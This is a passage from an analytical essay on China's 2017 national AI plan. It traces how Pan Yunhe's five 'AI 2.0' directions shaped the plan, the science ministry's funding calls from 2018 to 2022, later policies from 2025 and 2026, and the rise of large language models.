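Of the three extra theories, advanced machine learning owes the most to AI 2.0. It aims for AI that people can explain and that generalises well, and Pan complained that deep learning lacked both qualities. But its individual topics, such as learning from few examples and learning while protecting privacy, are not in his paper. Brain-inspired computing fits his agenda less well, because he wanted AI to move on from simulating human intelligence. Quantum computing does not appear in his paper. Brain science and quantum computing both had their own state projects among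 the "N", and those projects are a more likely source for these two theories than AI 2.0.

The three extra technologies are virtual reality, computing chips and natural language processing. Pan touches on virtual reality when he discusses augmented reality, and he mentions language understanding and translation but makes neither a separate direction. The addition of chips reflects a worry that he hardly discusses. The State Council admits that China is well behind developed countries in high-end chips, basic theory and core algorithms. Even so, it wants algorithms at the core of the technology, with data and hardware as the foundation, which agrees with the lesson Pan drew from Japan's fifth-generation computer.

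Pan's paper has no timetable or targets. The State Council sets goals in three steps.

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws, ethics and policy; ability to assess and control safety |
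| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete system of laws, ethics and policy |

To meet their targets exactly, the core industries would have to grow about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 percent a year after that. The State Council does not define "core" or "related" industries, so a statistician could make the targets easier or harder to meet by changing which industries count. It also gives no figure for its own spending.

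The plan departs further from Pan's proposals on defence, because all the uses he proposed were civilian. The State Council wants AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment, and it encourages strong civilian research teams to work on defence projects. This is part of "civil-military integration", a policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the two sectors. The policy also applies to the five directions, because the State Council wants research on the plan's basic theories and key technologies to be organised for joint use from the start. This has no basis in Pan's paper, though Zhang and colleagues had discussed military uses in their review.

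The plan also gives AI a part in governing society. Pan had hoped that AI would help to run cities and had listed "intelligent security" as a use of cross-media intelligence. The State Council goes much further, writing that AI can track changes in the public's thinking and psychology and is irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. It wants police equipment that combines video analysis with biometric identification, and courts that use AI to collect evidence and analyse cases. At the briefing, Li Meng gave the milder example of cameras that warn officials before something goes wrong, whereas existing ones only helped them to review events afterwards.

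Law, ethics and safety take up two sections of the plan, and almost none of this material comes from Pan's paper. Pan mentions warnings that AI could end the human race, but only as a sign of how much attention the field was getting. The State Council asks for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and the legal status of AI, and for a code of conduct for AI designers. Regulators would hold designers accountable and supervise how others use their products. A separate platform would develop safety tests for algorithms. The State Council wants officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

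These provisions are meant to promote growth as well as limit risk. The State Council wants early safety rules for driverless cars and service robots partly so that companies can deploy these machines quickly. When a reporter at the briefing raised the controversy over a Baidu driverless car on one of Beijing's ring roads, Li Meng replied that the effects of AI were controllable overall. He added that, in the long run, new technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed.

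### Competition and cooperation

Pan wanted China to act quickly, but he did not describe AI as a contest between countries. The State Council does so from the first paragraph of its plan, where it sets out to build a "first-mover advantage", and later writes of seizing the strategic initiative and occupying the "commanding heights" of AI. The English translation makes the 2030 goal sound a little more aggressive than it is. Creemers and colleagues translate the goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", but the Chinese word for "primary" (主要) can equally mean "major", which is how they translate it in the plan's reference to the world's "major developed countries". The goal could be to become one of several leading centres.

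The plan also covers international cooperation in more detail than Pan, who gave it a single sentence. The State Council encourages Chinese researchers to work with the best foreign institutes and invites foreign companies to open research centres in China. It proposes joint research centres through the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas investment and construction. It also proposes an international AI organisation whose members would set standards together. Li Meng told the Financial Times at the briefing that leading foreign companies were welcome to take part in China's AI research and industry.

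Much of this cooperation would also help China compete. The State Council wants to recruit top foreign scientists, help Chinese companies buy firms abroad, and use technical standards to carry Chinese products into foreign markets. It comes closest to Pan's proposal when it calls for joint work on international rules and more research on problems that all countries share, such as safety supervision and "robot alienation". It doesn't explain the latter phrase, which seems to mean robots turning against their makers' purposes.

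## What became of the five directions after 2017

The science ministry built much of its first round of research funding under the 2017 plan around the five directions. In later rounds it kept them as a general aim but chose more and more of the tasks on other grounds.

### The advisory committee and the ministries' office

On November 15, 2017, the ministry held a meeting to launch the plan and the major project. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pieced together the meeting's results from Chinese government and media reports. The government set up a promotion office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and a 27-member strategic advisory committee headed by Pan. Wang Zhigang, the incoming science minister, said the committee would advise on "major deployments" in AI.

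The committee looks like a continuation of the Academy's consulting project, with Pan in charge of both. It had 17 academicians, including Pan, and five members from industry. All six of the project's group leaders and three of its 11 deputies got seats, so a third of the committee had helped to lead the project. Six members (Li Wei, Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning, Wu Cheng, Li Bohu and Chen Chun) were also among the eight colleagues Pan had thanked in his 2016 paper for their conversations. Of the five people from Zhejiang University on the project's roster, only Pan and Chen joined the committee.

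It is harder to tell how much the committee did. Min Wanli, an industry member, told a Chinese newspaper that its job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance, especially on the AI industry. Apart from the launch, CSET found reports of only one event that the whole committee attended, a promotion office conference in February 2019. Members may well have given advice in smaller meetings or in private. The publisher of Pan's 2026 book still lists him as the committee's director.

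### The major project's calls for proposals

The major project, the "1" in the plan's "1+N" arrangement, was supposed to be the main source of money for the five directions. At the July 2017 briefing, Li Meng said that the leadership had added it to "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", a group of 15 large state research projects, making it the sixteenth. According to the State Council Information Office transcript, Qin Yong listed the surrounding programmes as big data, cloud computing, intelligent manufacturing, robotics, quantum computing, quantum communication and brain science. Several of these overlap with the five directions, so a topic dropped from the major project could still get state money elsewhere.

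The ministry published the first call as *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* ("2018 application guide for the major project"). It reused the title, changing only the year, for its 2020, 2021 and 2022 calls. In all four, the ministry listed the five directions by name and made continued work on them the general aim, but it never used them as task headings. The last column of the table shows how many task titles include a direction's name or a close variant, such as "autonomous unmanned systems".

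| Call | Planned state money | Tasks | Headings, with number of tasks | Titles naming a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million yuan | 16 | Basic theory (7), common technologies (7), sensing and chips (2) | 7 |
| 2020 | 560 million yuan | 22 | Basic theory (5), common technologies (11), sensing and chips (1), economic and social applications (5) | 2 |
| 2021 | 534 million yuan | 21 | Basic theory (3), hardware and software (8), economic and social applications (7), social governance (3) | 2 |
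| 2022 | 472 million yuan | 16 | Basic theory (2), AI for science (2), common technologies (3), hardware and software (3), applications (6) | 0 |

The four calls add up to about 2.4 billion yuan. Actual spending was probably higher, because the ministry expected most applicants outside basic theory to find other funding. In 2018, for every yuan from the state, applicants had to raise at least one yuan from other sources for common technologies and two for chips. By 2021, two farming tasks required four yuan. This fits Li Meng's statement at the briefing that the state would handle core, long-range work and leave the rest to companies.

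The influence of the five directions is easiest to see in 2018. Five of that year's seven tasks on common technologies cover knowledge engines, cross-media reasoning, crowd intelligence, human–machine collaboration and unmanned systems, in the same order as the plan's list of key technologies. The theory tasks are also close to what Pan and his colleagues had asked for:

- For cross-media intelligence, researchers were to move from finding correlations to inferring causes. They would combine patterns learned from the data with reasoning from common-sense knowledge.
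- For crowd intelligence, they were to develop the computable incentives that the plan had asked for, and to explain how individual contributions add up to something more.
- For hybrid-augmented intelligence, they were to keep a person "in the loop", so that the weaknesses of AI would not lead to risky decisions or a loss of control.

Big data intelligence is the only one of the five directions that does not appear in a task title. The task on knowledge engines does cover its main idea, though, and the goal of the first task was to overcome the limits that big data and other requirements placed on neural networks.

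In 2020 the ministry turned to more specific products. Its tasks included translating between Chinese and languages such as Kazakh and Thai, marking handwritten exam papers, spotting financial risks and analysing tumour scans. Several tasks continued the five directions, though only the one on "hybrid-augmented" online education had a direction's exact name in its title. Another task was to build cars whose driver and software share control, which is a form of hybrid-augmented intelligence. Another was to get at least 100 unmanned machines to cooperate on jobs such as disaster relief. Applicants for a theory task on reasoning in open environments could test their results in cross-media, autonomous, crowd or hybrid-augmented intelligence.

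The 2021 call has the clearest test of any of Pan's ideas. For a task on difficult medical cases, applicants had to build a system in which doctors, patients and software agents debate a diagnosis over several rounds. In a double-blind trial, teams of doctors and machines had to score higher on average than teams of doctors alone. This tests only half of Pan's "1 + 1 > 2", because the ministry did not ask for a comparison with the machine working alone.

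By 2022 the ministry had added a heading for AI in scientific research. One task under it was to build a shared computing platform and a "crowd intelligence community" of at least 100,000 users around it. The consultation draft, *2022年度项目申报指南建议*, had set the figure at a million. Scientific research was one of the two uses that Pan had suggested for crowd intelligence. The draft lists only tasks and does not mention the five directions as a group, but the final version does, so the omission was not a change of policy.

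The final call, dated August 12, 2022, also has a task on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Applicants had to support the training of models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and make them work across languages and media. The ministry offered to fund up to eight projects for a year each and then keep funding the best. In principle, experts who had helped write the major project's implementation plan or that year's guide could not apply for any task in the call. This would have made it harder for Pan's circle to both advise on the programme and receive its grants.

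The programme continued after these calls. In November 2025, its office invited applications for the first batch of 2025 projects, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025).

### The policy documents of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, its most important recent policy on AI. None of the five directions appears by name in the Chinese text. The State Council lists six areas where it wants people to use AI, rather than kinds of intelligent system. The areas are science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. It wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) to exceed 70 percent by 2027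 and 90 percent by 2030.

A policy about using AI has less need for a research agenda than the 2017 plan did. But where the State Council discusses research, it asks for new model architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models. It wants companies to sell "Model as a Service" and "Agent as a Service". It puts the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordination, whereas in 2017 the office for promoting the plan was in the science ministry.

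Some of the older ideas remain. The State Council hopes for an economy and society marked by "human-computer coordination, cross-sector integration, and co-creation and sharing", a phrase it had already applied to the economy in the 2017 plan. It wants people and machines to work together in social science, teaching and the workplace, better processing of "cross-modal" scientific data, and more agricultural drones and robots. These aims correspond to hybrid-augmented, cross-media and autonomous intelligence respectively, but by 2025 they were common worldwide, so they are weak evidence of Pan's continuing influence.

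The five-year plan for 2026–2030 is a little closer to the old list. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that the draft encouraged innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body, such as a robot) and "swarm intelligence". The last is probably crowd intelligence under its usual misleading translation. If so, the draft still names one of Pan's five directions, though its place beside agents and robots suggests that it may now mean groups of cooperating machines more than people on the internet. The text that Hubei Daily (2026) printed on March 14 also lists embodied intelligence among the industries intended as new sources of growth.

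According to Xinhua, the draft also proposed exploring paths to artificial general intelligence. This is a considerable change from the outlook behind Pan's 60-year forecast.

On July 31, 2025, the Academy released a much longer list, of almost 300 technologies that it expected to matter over the next five to ten years, according to China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025). It sorted them into information engineering, the transformation of industry and other disciplines, and AI in daily life. The article's examples include multimodal large models, "super general-purpose agents" and embodied intelligence. The example closest to one of Pan's directions is "intelligent unmanned systems", since the plan used nearly the same name for autonomous intelligent systems. The article mentions only about ten of the entries, so the list may also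 include others of the five directions.

### AI 2.0 in Pan's recent book

Pan's own scheme has changed much less. His 2026 book in English presents the results of the Academy's project. It has an introduction, one chapter for each direction in the order he used in 2016, and a chapter on applications. The publisher calls the five directions the "driving forces" of new-generation AI. The book renames crowd intelligence "collective intelligence" and approaches it through the study of complex systems. It also renames autonomous intelligent systems "intelligent autonomous unmanned systems".

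The agenda's label has changed more than its contents. In January 2018, half a year after the State Council had chosen a different name, Pan still called his journal's second special issue on the subject "artificial intelligence 2.0". The 2026 book uses the government's term, "new-generation artificial intelligence", in its title, and "AI 2.0" appears in its description as part of the name of the Academy's project. None of the chapter titles mentions language models, foundation models or agents. The book probably has this structure because the Academy's study passed its final review in 2018.

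### The five directions and large language models

Large language models have become the centre of AI since 2017, so they are the obvious test of Pan's foresight. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and can then do many tasks they were not separately trained for. Nobody seems to have published a direct assessment of how well the five directions anticipated them.

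The closest thing to an assessment of the five directions is a broader review of the plan by Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy. In *China's Path to Artificial Intelligence Development*, Gong (2024) recalls taking part in a 2020 evaluation that found the plan on track, with 15 open innovation platforms in place. Until then, he writes, most applications of AI had made judgements, such as recognising what was in an image. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, marked the move to large models that generate new material. The plan therefore passed its first evaluation just as the field was changing direction, and being on schedule in 2020 is not evidence that its designers had foreseen the change.

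Cross-media intelligence has held up best. Leading models now handle text, images and sound together, much as Pan had hoped. Hybrid-augmented intelligence has also held up to some extent, because developers use human ratings to train chatbots and many people now work with chatbots. But the directions are so broad that almost any success in AI would fit at least one of them. For example, any model trained on a lot of text could count as big data intelligence. None of the five includes the idea that mattered most, which was to train one very large model on general text and use it for nearly everything.

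The major project's calls suggest that the ministry did not expect this either. Language was not one of the five directions, and the State Council had added it to the plan separately. The 2018 call had no task devoted to language. In 2020 the ministry asked for general language models, but it wanted researchers to base their analysis of meaning on knowledge graphs, which Pan's colleagues favoured. Its first task on foundation models came in 2022. By Gong's account, several Chinese models had already reached hundreds of billions of parameters by 2021, so the major project was following the field. Gong does not credit the five directions with those models.

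A defender of Pan could still argue that his main technical idea, combining data with human knowledge, will matter more in the long run. Gong, who takes a similar view, expects natural limits to what larger models can achieve, worries about their energy use, and cites Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University on the need to join knowledge to data. Models have improved a great deal since Gong wrote in November 2024, which makes his point about limits less persuasive. The Chinese government is hedging, at least in basic research. The *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, which CSET translated, offers money for "explainable and generalizable" AI, the two qualities that Pan found missing in deep learning. It covers generative large models as well as models based on the brain and on human cognition.
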